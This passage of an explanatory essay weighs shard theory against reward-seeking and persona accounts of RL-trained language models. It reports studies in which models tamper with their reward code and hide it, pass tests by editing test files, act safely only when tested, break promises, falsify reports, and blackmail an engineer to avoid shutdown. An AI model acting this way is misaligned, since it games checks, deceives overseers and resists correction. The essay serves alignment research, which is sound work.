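$$P(\text{character}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x,\text{character})\;P(\text{character})$$

Suppose the model assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. A malicious programmer would write insecure code half the time, and an honest one would do it by mistake 1% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the probability of malice from 1% to about 34%, which makes everything else that malicious characters do more likely too. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows how training on one narrow behavior could change many others.

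The three accounts lead to different predictions about the experiments in this section. The persona predictions below follow Marks and colleagues fairly closely, except for the one about graders. The rest are inferences from the definitions.

| What the researchers change | Shard theory | Reward-seeking | Learned persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief about what the grader rewards | Behavior changes only where training has built a motive concerning graders | Behavior follows the new belief wherever the model expects a grader | Behavior changes if the Assistant is the sort of character who works for grades |
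| The prompt, while the trained response stays the same | The lesson changes if different thoughts were active | The lesson stays the same if the response still earns reward | The lesson changes if the response now suggests a different character |
| The setting, between training and testing | The lesson carries over to settings that trigger the same shards | The lesson carries over if the model expects similar grading | The lesson carries over wherever the model plays the same character |
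| The documents the model reads, with no reward | Few direct predictions | Only beliefs about grading matter | The character changes |

The accounts can also be true together. A shard could concern graders, and the Assistant could be a character who wants good grades.

### From flattery to tampering

In an early experiment, Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that learned to cheat in small ways would go on to alter its own reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarizes the study. They trained a model in a series of environments that each rewarded some kind of cheating, starting with agreeing with the user's politics and progressing to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last environment, used only for testing, the model had access to a version of its own code and could edit the function that computed its reward.

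The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about once in 730, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model given only ordinary helpfulness training never tried it in 100,000 trials. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and had given it a hidden scratchpad for planning, which made tampering easier to think of than usual.

Editing the reward function is reward optimization in Turner's sense, and here it developed from specification gaming without direct training. But a model whose main goal was reward, and which understood the code, should have tampered far more often than once in 730 trials. The result is less consistent with a settled goal than with a weak tendency that a few situations triggered.

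Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced tampering but didn't eliminate it, while general training for harmlessness made no significant difference. Shard theory can explain the reduction if flattery and tampering used some of the same computations, and the persona account can explain it if the Assistant became a more honest character. It is less obvious why a pure reward-seeker would tamper less after learning that flattery was no longer rewarded.

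*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four more recent environments with loopholes that the models had to discover for themselves. Among other things, models learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, and to change an exposed score field. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer watching only that performance would have missed the exploits. The exploits transferred to other environments only to a limited extent, and in several cases they lasted longer when a model learned them through reinforcement than when it copied them from another model. Shard theory roughly predicts this limited transfer, but a character who cheats only when the opportunity is obvious would behave in much the same way.

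### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers can test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader by changing those beliefs and seeing whether its behavior changes. A simple way is to describe the grader in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gives an example in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But capable models often recognize such a prompt as a test and then do whatever they think the testers want to see.

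In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so that the model couldn't just imitate the behavior.

A single new belief turned out to be ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style of code, decided that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. So Højmark and colleagues always gave the grader an opponent. They trained two copies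 of each model, one on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers its opposite, and one on documents with these preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies produce the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always obeys the grader, −100 for one that always obeys the other authority, and zero for one that ignores both.

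The opposing authorities were OpenAI's leadership, the users of language models, and a fictional European law that served as a control. Most of the experiments used features of coding style that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The documents for each pair of opposed preferences totaled about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments), half for each authority.

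Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models with known loyalties. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user appeared to favor the grader slightly. The researchers attributed this to the training rather than the measurement, because the original model already favored the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the method's accuracy less certain for models with mixed loyalties.

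### The promise that o3 broke

The main results come from four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. None had been through safety training. Højmark and colleagues retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of belief, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader gap grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints against every opposing authority. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

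That comparison matters because if later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, they should also have become more responsive to users, leadership and European law. The researchers considered several other explanations, including that longer reasoning gave the model more chances to recall the documents, and found that none accounted for the trend.

They then moved from quotation marks to a more serious behavior, breaking a promise. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming assignment without the tool. One copy of each checkpoint read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read documents with these preferences swapped.

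| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentage points can exaggerate or hide a change when rates are close to 0 or 100%, so for the style features Højmark and colleagues mainly compared log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of doing something and not doing it. On that scale, the gap in the promise task grew from about 0.75 to 4.2, so the choice of scale does not explain the increase. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

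The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the 78-point gap therefore comes from the other copy, which largely stopped breaking its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty. This would be expected if the model already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, as the graders in its coding environments presumably did. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discussed honesty at length.

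One transcript shows how the late checkpoint could reach its decision. The model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an unfinished task, and decided to make the promise and break it. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript because it was striking, and they warn that what a model writes often doesn't match what it does. When the prompt described the grader, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about it in 30–32% of transcripts. The large difference between them appeared only when the researchers changed the checkpoints' beliefs.

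### Training a model to cheat its tests

Redwood Research separately trained GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks with a reward for passing the unit tests, and the model learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap on short Python problems, using the choice between two ways of building a list. Averaged over the three opponents, the gap was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the one that had learned to cheat.

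A narrow habit of editing test files would not produce this effect. The invented documents never mentioned test files, and the way a program builds a list has nothing to do with cheating. If reward had strengthened only the exploit, a grader's style preferences should have influenced the model no more than before. Shard theory can still explain the result if thoughts about the grader were active while the model worked out how to cheat, because reward would then have strengthened those thoughts too.

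The size of the effect varied considerably between models, even with similar training. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model that Redwood Research trained in the same way, the gap grew from 2 points to 15. This agrees with Redwood Research's earlier observation that Kimi K2.5 was slower to seek reward and reasoned about it less openly.

### What the grader gap says about the 2022 forecast

Turner's robot kept putting trash in the can after it had worked out what the reward button did. By contrast, the late o3 checkpoint usually left a programming task unfinished once it believed that the grader now rewarded honesty, even though its training had presumably rewarded it many times for finishing such tasks. In the tests for the Door Key agent, that kind of switch was the sign of a reward-seeker.

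The direction of the trend also counts against the forecast. Turner expected that motives tied to the task would prevent reward from becoming the main goal, but in this run more reinforcement made beliefs about the grader more influential, as Christiano's objection would suggest.

However, as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would break the promise under one belief and keep it under the other. A devaluation test might separate them. Researchers could train another copy on documents in which training is over and nobody will use the scores, then see whether it still sides with the grader.

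The experiment also doesn't quite apply Turner's test for a reward optimizer, because it rarely forces the model to choose between the task and the reward. Choosing one kind of quotation mark doesn't interfere with the task, and when the grader rewards finishing, the model can get the reward by doing the task. Only the copy that believed in an honest grader had to give up the task, and it could instead keep a promise, which the model may have been inclined to do anyway. A stricter version would offer the reward for doing something pointless.

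Alternatively, the model may take the grader's preference as the best evidence of what "doing the task" means. The documents rule out one version of this explanation, because they state that the leadership wants the opposite, but they don't cover everyone whose wishes might matter. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they didn't test, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

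In shard theory's terms, o3 may have acquired a grader-shard. Rewards in coding environments would have strengthened thoughts about what the tests check, and similar environments would later have activated them. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on some inputs and not others. In their results, it grew clearly on short Python problems and the promise task, but the evidence was mixed on programming exercises from a standard benchmark and on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma. If only resemblance to training mattered, the standard exercises should have shown one of the clearest effects. But the models may have failed to recall the documents there, so the variation is weak evidence either way.

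The trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that OpenAI had not yet trained for safety. Højmark and colleagues report related evidence from Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 had internal representations of its grader, including when its written reasoning didn't mention one. Suppressing these representations lowered the model's reward in training and changed its behavior, mainly in style and presentation. So the grader can influence a model without appearing in its written reasoning, but this doesn't establish that the model's goal is to please the grader.

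### The same behavior under a different prompt

If reward strengthens whatever the model was thinking when it earned the reward, changing those thoughts should change what the model learns, even if its behavior stays the same. Researchers have done something like this with *inoculation prompting*, in which they change the training prompt to include a request for the behavior they don't want the model to adopt more widely.

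The insecure-code experiment is the simplest example. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious if the user's prompt explicitly requests insecure code. In the Bayesian illustration, an honest programmer and a malicious one would both supply insecure code when asked, perhaps 90% of the time. The example therefore gives no evidence about which of them the Assistant is, and the probability of malice stays at 1%.

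Shard theory offers a different explanation. With the original prompt, the model might produce the security hole through thoughts about deceiving the user, which training would then strengthen. With the new prompt, it can produce the hole by following instructions, so training strengthens instruction-following instead. The new prompt may also become part of the context that triggers the behavior, so that the model writes insecure code only when asked.

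These experiments trained models to imitate examples, without rewards, but inoculation prompting has also had some success with reinforcement. Højmark and colleagues describe earlier work, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which rewarding models for cheating made them misbehave on quite different prompts. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable partly prevented this. Cheating earned the same reward whether or not the model was told this, so a model that cared only about its score would have no obvious reason to learn different things in the two cases. Reward-seeking can explain the difference only with a further assumption, for instance that cheating against instructions teaches the model to distinguish what the grader rewards from what the developers want.

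The remedy is incomplete in a way that shard theory would predict. Højmark and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues on *conditional misalignment*, in which common remedies appear to work but leave misbehavior that certain contexts still trigger. A proponent of the persona account could say that the model has learned to play two characters and switches between them, but would then need to explain what causes the switch. Shard theory is supposed to explain this by context.

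### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Claude 4 did this and which kinds of training would stop it.

They considered whether the training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that it had mostly just failed to cover the situation. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations with a user in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario it was an agent reading and sending email. Good behavior learned in one context had not carried over to another, as shard theory would predict. On the persona account, the model may have behaved as it did because the scenario reads like the start of a dramatic story, which it continued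 with the kind of AI that such stories usually contain.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of written examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines a similar temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
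| The AI declines and discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI makes the same choice in similar situations, but the examples with reasons worked much better. That fits Turner's emphasis on the thinking behind an action, although here the researchers trained the model directly on the reasons rather than relying on reward to strengthen them.

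The effect of the advice examples is harder for a narrow version of shard theory to explain. In these examples the model had no tools, faced no temptation of its own and did nothing except give advice, yet training on them improved its behavior when it was itself the agent. The persona account predicts this fairly directly, because someone who gives thoughtful ethical advice is less likely to be a blackmailer. Shard theory needs to assume that the same ethical concepts are active in both situations. That may well be true, but the theory gave no reason to expect beforehand that the advice examples would carry over so much better than bare refusals.

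Training on temptations like those in the test improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehavior on separate, broader audits. The much smaller set of advice examples did better on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. One would expect this behavior from a reward-seeker that had learned only what this sort of test rewards, or from a model with a shard for resisting one kind of temptation.

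In the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story was called something other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped acting as the character that safety training had shaped. A shard theorist could say instead that the name "Claude" was part of what triggered the trained values. An experimenter could test these explanations by keeping the name and changing the AI's personality in the story, since personality is what matters only in the first explanation.

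One of their experiments did use reinforcement. They took training prompts in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model did not need. The model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios with these prompts than with the plain conversations. According to shard theory, varied contexts would keep good behavior from becoming tied to plain conversation. This is one of the theory's more useful predictions for developers, though the measured benefit was small.

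### Values that come from reading

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AIs behaving well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and this training used no reward. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement in harmlessness environments.

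Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, separated the effect of reading from the effect of later training. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an example in which they trained two copies of a model to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. One copy had first read documents that explained these preferences as pro-American, and the other had read documents that explained them in terms of affordability. Afterward, the first copy leaned toward pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

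Both copies had learned from identical examples of behavior, so those examples alone couldn't have predicted their values. This is a problem for shard theory's original aim of predicting a learner's values from its rewards. Predicting a language model's values would also require knowing what it had read about the behavior that training encouraged. But Li and colleagues trained the copies on examples, not rewards, and as The Decoder notes, they didn't test whether the effect would survive the stronger pressure of reinforcement.

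OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. The effect also didn't extend to more realistic tests of conversations and agents, where models that had read about aligned AIs scored about the same as models that had read about misaligned ones. In Anthropic's experiment the documents' benefit lasted, perhaps because the reinforcement was aimed at harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Reasoning training may not have helped preserve what the documents taught.

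Anthropic's assessment had become more cautious by the end of the year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is closer to shard theory than to the view that a model has a single character whose traits appear everywhere, though the advice experiment shows that some lessons do generalize across contexts.

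Researchers may also find it harder to tell what a given reward has strengthened. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model like that earns a reward, the transcript may not show whether the model was thinking about the user, the task or the grader, so researchers would have to examine its internal activity.

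## Is the account defined well enough to test?

To find a shard in a model's internal activity, researchers need to know what would count as one. Critics have complained since 2022 that shard theory offers little guidance on this, and its proponents have partly agreed. The problem affects how strongly the evidence from rats, mazes and language models supports the theory, because a loose enough account could fit an agent that chases useless keys, one that ignores them and one that cares only about its grader.

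### Missing definitions

In December 2022 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reduced shard theory to nine claims and assessed each one. Chan sympathized with much of the program but found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He also found no account of what form a shard's bid takes, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids.

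The formula used earlier for the baby's choice between juice and a friendly adult adds up the shards' bids and turns the totals into probabilities, so the strength of each shard alone determines the result when both are active. If the baby goes for the juice 88% of the time when only the juice-shard is active, and 27% when only the social shard is, the formula predicts 73% when both are. A measured rate of 50% would refute the formula but not shard theory, because Pope and Turner never committed to adding bids.

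Chan also doubted that dividing an agent into parts tells us much about it. We can divide any policy into fragments that cover different situations, even the policy of an agent with one fixed goal. The division is informative only if we also claim that the parts have different values.

Leon Lang, who found parts of the program persuasive, encountered a related problem in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. Lang defines shards as computations that were useful for getting reward in the past. This definition excludes the computations behind useless actions that happened to come just before a reward, though training strengthens those too. A trained agent therefore contains both kinds of computation, and calling only one kind a shard doesn't help predict what the agent will do. Pope and Turner's wording doesn't mention usefulness, so a useless habit of turning in a corner might count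 as part of a shard under their definition but not under Lang's.

The meaning of "value" has also changed. In 2022, Pope and Turner used it for any contextual influence on decisions. In the 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope described two components, a tendency to think of certain plans and a preference among the plans that come to mind. For example, someone imagining a rescue from a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws the victim clear. Filan objected that people also think first of plans that are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that what people call values are mostly the parts of their planning that they and others endorse. This definition is narrower, but it is hard to test on a maze-running mouse, which can't report which of its tendencies it endorses.

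### Theory, language or frame

The researcher Jacy Reese Anthis expected a theory to be a falsifiable generalization about data and had trouble finding one in the shard theory posts. Anthis thought Pope and Turner were mostly building a language in which someone might later state a theory, much as statisticians developed diagrams and notation for causal claims. The word "shard" also seemed less central than Anthis expected, since the main essay would lose little if "value" replaced it.

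Turner replied that calling the work a theory "may have been a mistake". He wrote that it did not yet make precise predictions, though it did make informal ones, such as the one about red exits in mazes. When another critic complained that informal ideas are hard to check, Turner answered that people can grade a prediction even if the reasoning behind it is hard to spell out. This is true, but in that case a wrong prediction counts more against the forecaster's judgment than against the theory, since another shard theorist might have reasoned differently from the same ideas.

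Ngo was harsher, writing that shard theory was not even a hypothesis. He thought it restated a common view among machine-learning researchers, that a network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He wanted to know how such rules combine into an agent that pursues goals. Another commenter pointed to the same gap in Turner's diamond story, which starts with simple rules and ends with shards that negotiate.

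Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. He had burned out before getting past the introductory material, and had turned to experiments because he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several situational shards. But he thought Ngo's comparison missed a difference. Turner pictures heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, while he thinks people commonly picture a collection of shallow statistical rules. Researchers could test that difference by saving copies of a network throughout training and checking whether later abilities reuse earlier rules, provided they could recognize the rules.

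It is also unclear how long the account is supposed to apply. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, one participant thought it described current language models fairly well but did not rule out smarter ones that maximize a single goal or pursue reward. Another could not tell whether it was meant to hold after the more strategic shards had taken control. If it covers both stages, it fits an agent with many narrow motives as well as an agent with one. The account would exclude something only if its proponents said when an agent should change from the first kind to the second.

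### Old ideas under new names

One commenter on Pope and Turner's main essay thought that most of its claims were true or nearly true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. The commenter said similar ideas already existed in work on the brain as a prediction machine and on minds with many parts. The commenter also thought that the new claims were confused and that the new vocabulary made it harder for alignment researchers to find the older work.

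Shard theory has clear precedents. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* describes intelligence as built from simple parts. Since the 1990s, reinforcement learning researchers have studied "options", sub-policies that a higher-level controller switches on and off. One reader recalled a description of how the lamprey, a parasitic fish, chooses what to do. Separate brain regions for fleeing, feeding and nest-building send bids to the striatum, which selects the strongest and suppresses the rest. The reader took this as independent support for shard theory.

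An unoriginal claim can still be true, and Pope and Turner presented the assumptions about the brain as mainstream. But evidence for the borrowed parts doesn't automatically support the rest. The lamprey shows that a brain can choose among bids, but not that past rewards determine what the bids are for, or that a means can become an end.

### Too many free choices

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, described shard theory's plans for aligning AI as requiring "magic", meaning steps that nobody yet knows how to carry out. One such step is choosing how complicated to make the training environments. If they are too simple, the agent can succeed with rules that never refer to people. If they become complicated too quickly, training may fail or produce rules that the designers didn't intend. Steiner asked how anyone would know that a workable range exists and that they had found it.

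Turner preferred to say that the approach has many free parameters, and noted that he had listed many of the same open problems. He also thought that value formation might be so robust that most reasonable choices would work, whether or not anyone could know this in advance. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that it was robust. An experimenter could begin to test this by varying the choices and checking whether the agents still form the same values.

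Thomas Kwa's *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* lists what would have to be true for such a plan to work. The relation between rewards and learned behavior must not be hopelessly complicated, and relations that researchers measure in weak agents must still hold in strong ones. The agent must also turn its behavioral tendencies into stable values in a predictable way. Kwa doubted the last condition because of a personal example. Kwa's concern for animals came partly from the high status of such concern in the surrounding culture, partly from reasoning that animal suffering resembles human suffering, and partly from eating vegan for a month and deciding that the resulting intuitions were better. That outcome would be hard to predict from a record of rewards.

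Learners given identical rewards may still turn out differently. Proponents of shard theory sometimes claim that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but little on the design of its network. Chan tested this claim on small networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, and that represent those numbers with waves of certain frequencies. Four networks with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights, did not settle on the same frequencies. Three used four frequencies and the other used three. A network with a different design used up to 50.

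These differences concern how a network adds, not its values. But agents with equal scores can also differ in whether they collect useless keys. If the starting weights determine which agents do, we can at best use the reward schedule to predict how common such agents will be.

### Attempts at a formal model

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to attach numbers to the account. It imagines an agent with two shards, one that likes doughnuts and one that likes being thin, and gives each a number of bids for everything the agent perceives:

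| What the agent perceives | Doughnut-shard | Thinness-shard |
|---|---|---|
| A doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| A doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| A mirror | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The account doesn't specify whether the agent adds or multiplies the bids when several rows apply, and the choice can reverse a prediction. Suppose the agent's room has a mirror, and two neighboring rooms each contain a doughnut. The thinness-shard wins by 12 to 11 if the agent adds the bids, but the doughnut-shard wins by 25 to 10 if it multiplies them. The result would change again if a second doughnut counted for less than the first, which is likely under the framework.

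Unlike the 2022 essays, this proposal specifies how it could fail. A particular set of shards is wrong if no consistent table of bids predicts the agent's choices, or if the table is no shorter than a list of the choices themselves. Ten features that can each be present or absent give 1,024 kinds of room, while a table like this one needs 22 numbers. The shards would help explain the agent's behavior if those 22 numbers predicted it in all the rooms, but would only restate it if every kind of room needed its own entry.

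A reader asked what would stop someone from explaining any behavior as the result of a shard's bid, and suggested that shards must be fairly farsighted maximizers of expected utility. The reply was "Basically, yes." But Pope and Turner guess that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a thermostat is, so part of what makes the framework easier to test is an assumption they reject.

Another proposal defines what a single shard wants. Every action $a$ gets a rating $x(a)$ for some quality, such as honesty, and the shard scores it by

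$$U_x(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{later}} \mid a]\big)$$

where $X_{\text{later}}$ is the total honesty of the agent's later actions, $f$ and $g$ both have upper and lower limits, and the limits on $g$ are tighter. Suppose $f$ runs from 0 to 1 and $g$ from 0 to 0.3. The shard would accept a white lie that costs 0.1 now if it led to much more honesty later. It would never accept a betrayal that costs 0.8, because no future could make up the loss.

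This definition rules out some behavior, but it assumes that someone can already rate actions for honesty, and one reader objected that it was circular. The formula also leaves out reward, so it can't predict which shards training will produce. After the maze experiments, Turner wrote that they had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards. Such a definition would be more useful for finding shards in a network.

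### Explaining what people already knew

Most of Pope and Turner's examples explain behavior that was already familiar. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, many volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. Pope and Turner suggest that rewards from parents and teachers build shards for obedience, which the presence of an authority figure activates. They concede that they could not have predicted how many people would obey. Other theories of obedience also predict that authority matters, so the example doesn't favor shard theory over them.

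They also found a pigeon study that seemed to contradict their account of sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because of what one has already spent on it. They suggested that no theory fits every such result, or that they might have done the analysis wrong. Because the theory has so few explicit rules, a mistake in the analysis is hard to rule out, and almost any failure of the theory can be explained that way. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know, and speculated about imitation and the pain of being left alone.

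Pope and Turner do give one example of a claim their theory rules out. The claim is that people surrounded by tall sunflowers become timid and so easier to sell things to. Past experience with sunflowers might have made people like looking at them more, but Pope and Turner can think of no rewards that would have made people timid around them. They conclude that no such shard exists and that shard theory does not explain everything.

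The example is a weaker test than it looks. Pope and Turner invented the claim and knew it was false, so the example could not have refuted the theory. A commenter also came up with the kind of explanation that was supposed to be unavailable. Sunflowers might remind people of calm, natural places far from school and work, which experience might have linked with timidity. The theory has no rule for which situations count as similar, so whether it allows this explanation is unclear.

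The prediction also depends on each person's past. A child whose parents scolded her every summer in a field of sunflowers might well grow up timid around sunflowers. Shard theory rules out such timidity only in people without a suitable history, which is hard to check because nobody has a complete record of a person's rewards.

Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions. The reply was that the theory is easiest to refute through its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not do reinforcement learning. The theory as a whole is hard to test by experiment, according to the reply, because a person's shards depend so sensitively on past rewards and beliefs that many arrangements of values are possible.

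Refuting one of shard theory's assumptions would weaken the theory, though Turner's reply to Miller showed that it could survive without at least one of them. Confirming an assumption does little to support the theory. For example, Byrnes also believes that the brain does reinforcement learning, as do many people who don't think in terms of shards. Confirming that assumption would leave the distinctive parts of the account untested, such as separate motives with their own triggers.

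### One record, several motives

Kwa observed that shard theory does not remove the problem that different motives can produce identical behavior in training. For example, the Door Key agent's scoring formula has weights for the goal ($w_G$), the key ($w_K$) and reward ($w_R$), plus a habit term ($h$). Suppose the log-odds of fetching the key in a training room equal the sum of these four terms. If the agent fetches the key 98% of the time, the sum is about 4, which could come entirely from the goal weight, entirely from the key weight, or equally from all four terms.

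An experimenter can separate the terms by changing the situation, at least in an agent that can hold beliefs about reward. Ignoring the length of the detour, four measurements would be enough:

| Situation | What the log-odds measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, as in training | $w_G + w_K + w_R + h$ | 4 (98%) |
| Locked door, but the agent believes that the goal no longer earns reward | $w_G + w_K + h$ | 3.5 (97%) |
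| No door | $w_K + h$ | 1.5 (82%) |
| No door, and the key in an unfamiliar box | $w_K$ | 1 (73%) |

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives 0.5 for reward, 2 for the goal and 0.5 for habit, which leaves 1 for the key. This agent therefore values the key, but half as much as the goal.

The calculation assumes that the four terms stay the same from room to room, which contradicts shard theory. If removing the door also changes how active each shard is, the new room introduces up to four new unknowns but only one new measurement, so the experimenter can fit any result. The account is testable only with some limit on how activation can change, such as a rule that it depends on a few features the experimenter has listed beforehand.

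### Turner's terms for being wrong

Turner did set out in advance what would refute one part of the account, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). His forecast that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a major lab's technical report or a credible replication describes a trained system that meets three conditions:

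- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.
- It learned this from standard training, without instructions to maximize reward or demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and does not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

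A second forecast concerns the cause of the behavior. It fails only if the first forecast fails and there is also evidence that the behavior did not come from training on text about AI. A replication in a model trained without such text would count as evidence, as would a credible analysis that traced the behavior to reinforcement alone.

No published result appears to meet the first set of conditions. Denison's model tampered with its reward far too rarely. Højmark and colleagues didn't offer o3 reward for abandoning its task, and o3 didn't interfere with the reward signal.

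The conditions in the 2025 list are stricter than the definition of a reward optimizer in *Reward is not the optimization target*, which doesn't require an agent to interfere with the reward signal. A model that dropped its work to count to a thousand whenever counting earned more reward would fit that definition. It would not meet the list's third condition, because it would get the reward without interfering with the signal. A model that chose reward in 60% of cases would not meet the list's conditions either, although it would surprise most shard theorists.

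If the forecast holds, it will support shard theory only modestly, because it tests one consequence of the account and not its central mechanism. One commenter on Turner's post thought that a model would rarely stumble on a way to tamper with its reward in a serious training system. The commenter also thought that no one really expects an AI to care about literal reward, just as no one expects people to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes, but conceded that some people might expect this of an AI. An agent that plays a helpful character, or wants only to finish its tasks, would also fulfill the forecast without having any context-bound values. If the forecast fails, Turner intends to keep his other two claims about reward.

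### An experiment that could fail

A better test would train several groups of agents with the same final reward but different rewards for the steps leading to it, then check what each group still pursues when those steps no longer help it reach the final reward. Small agents in a grid world suit this test because the experimenter knows every reward they have received.

The agents could train in two kinds of room. In one there is a locked door and a key, and in the other there is neither. Every agent would then know how to cross an open room but would never have seen a useless key. In some rooms a glass box would cover the green square, so that all the agents learn to open boxes, but no box would contain a key until the test. There would be four groups:

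| Group | Reward at the goal | Extra reward | Return credited to fetching the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | None | 0.81 |
| Key bonus | 1 | 0.5 for the first pickup | 1.31 |
| Key potential | 1 | 0.45 for the pickup, which the agent later loses again | 0.81 |
| Ball bonus | 1 | 0.5 for first touching a ball that has no use | 0.81 |

In a short final phase, the experimenter would remove the balls and the extra rewards and train all the groups on the goal reward alone until they succeeded equally often. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from their training history. Agents with a bonus may learn faster and therefore get more practice with keys, so it would help to repeat the comparison among agents that had picked up the same number of keys.

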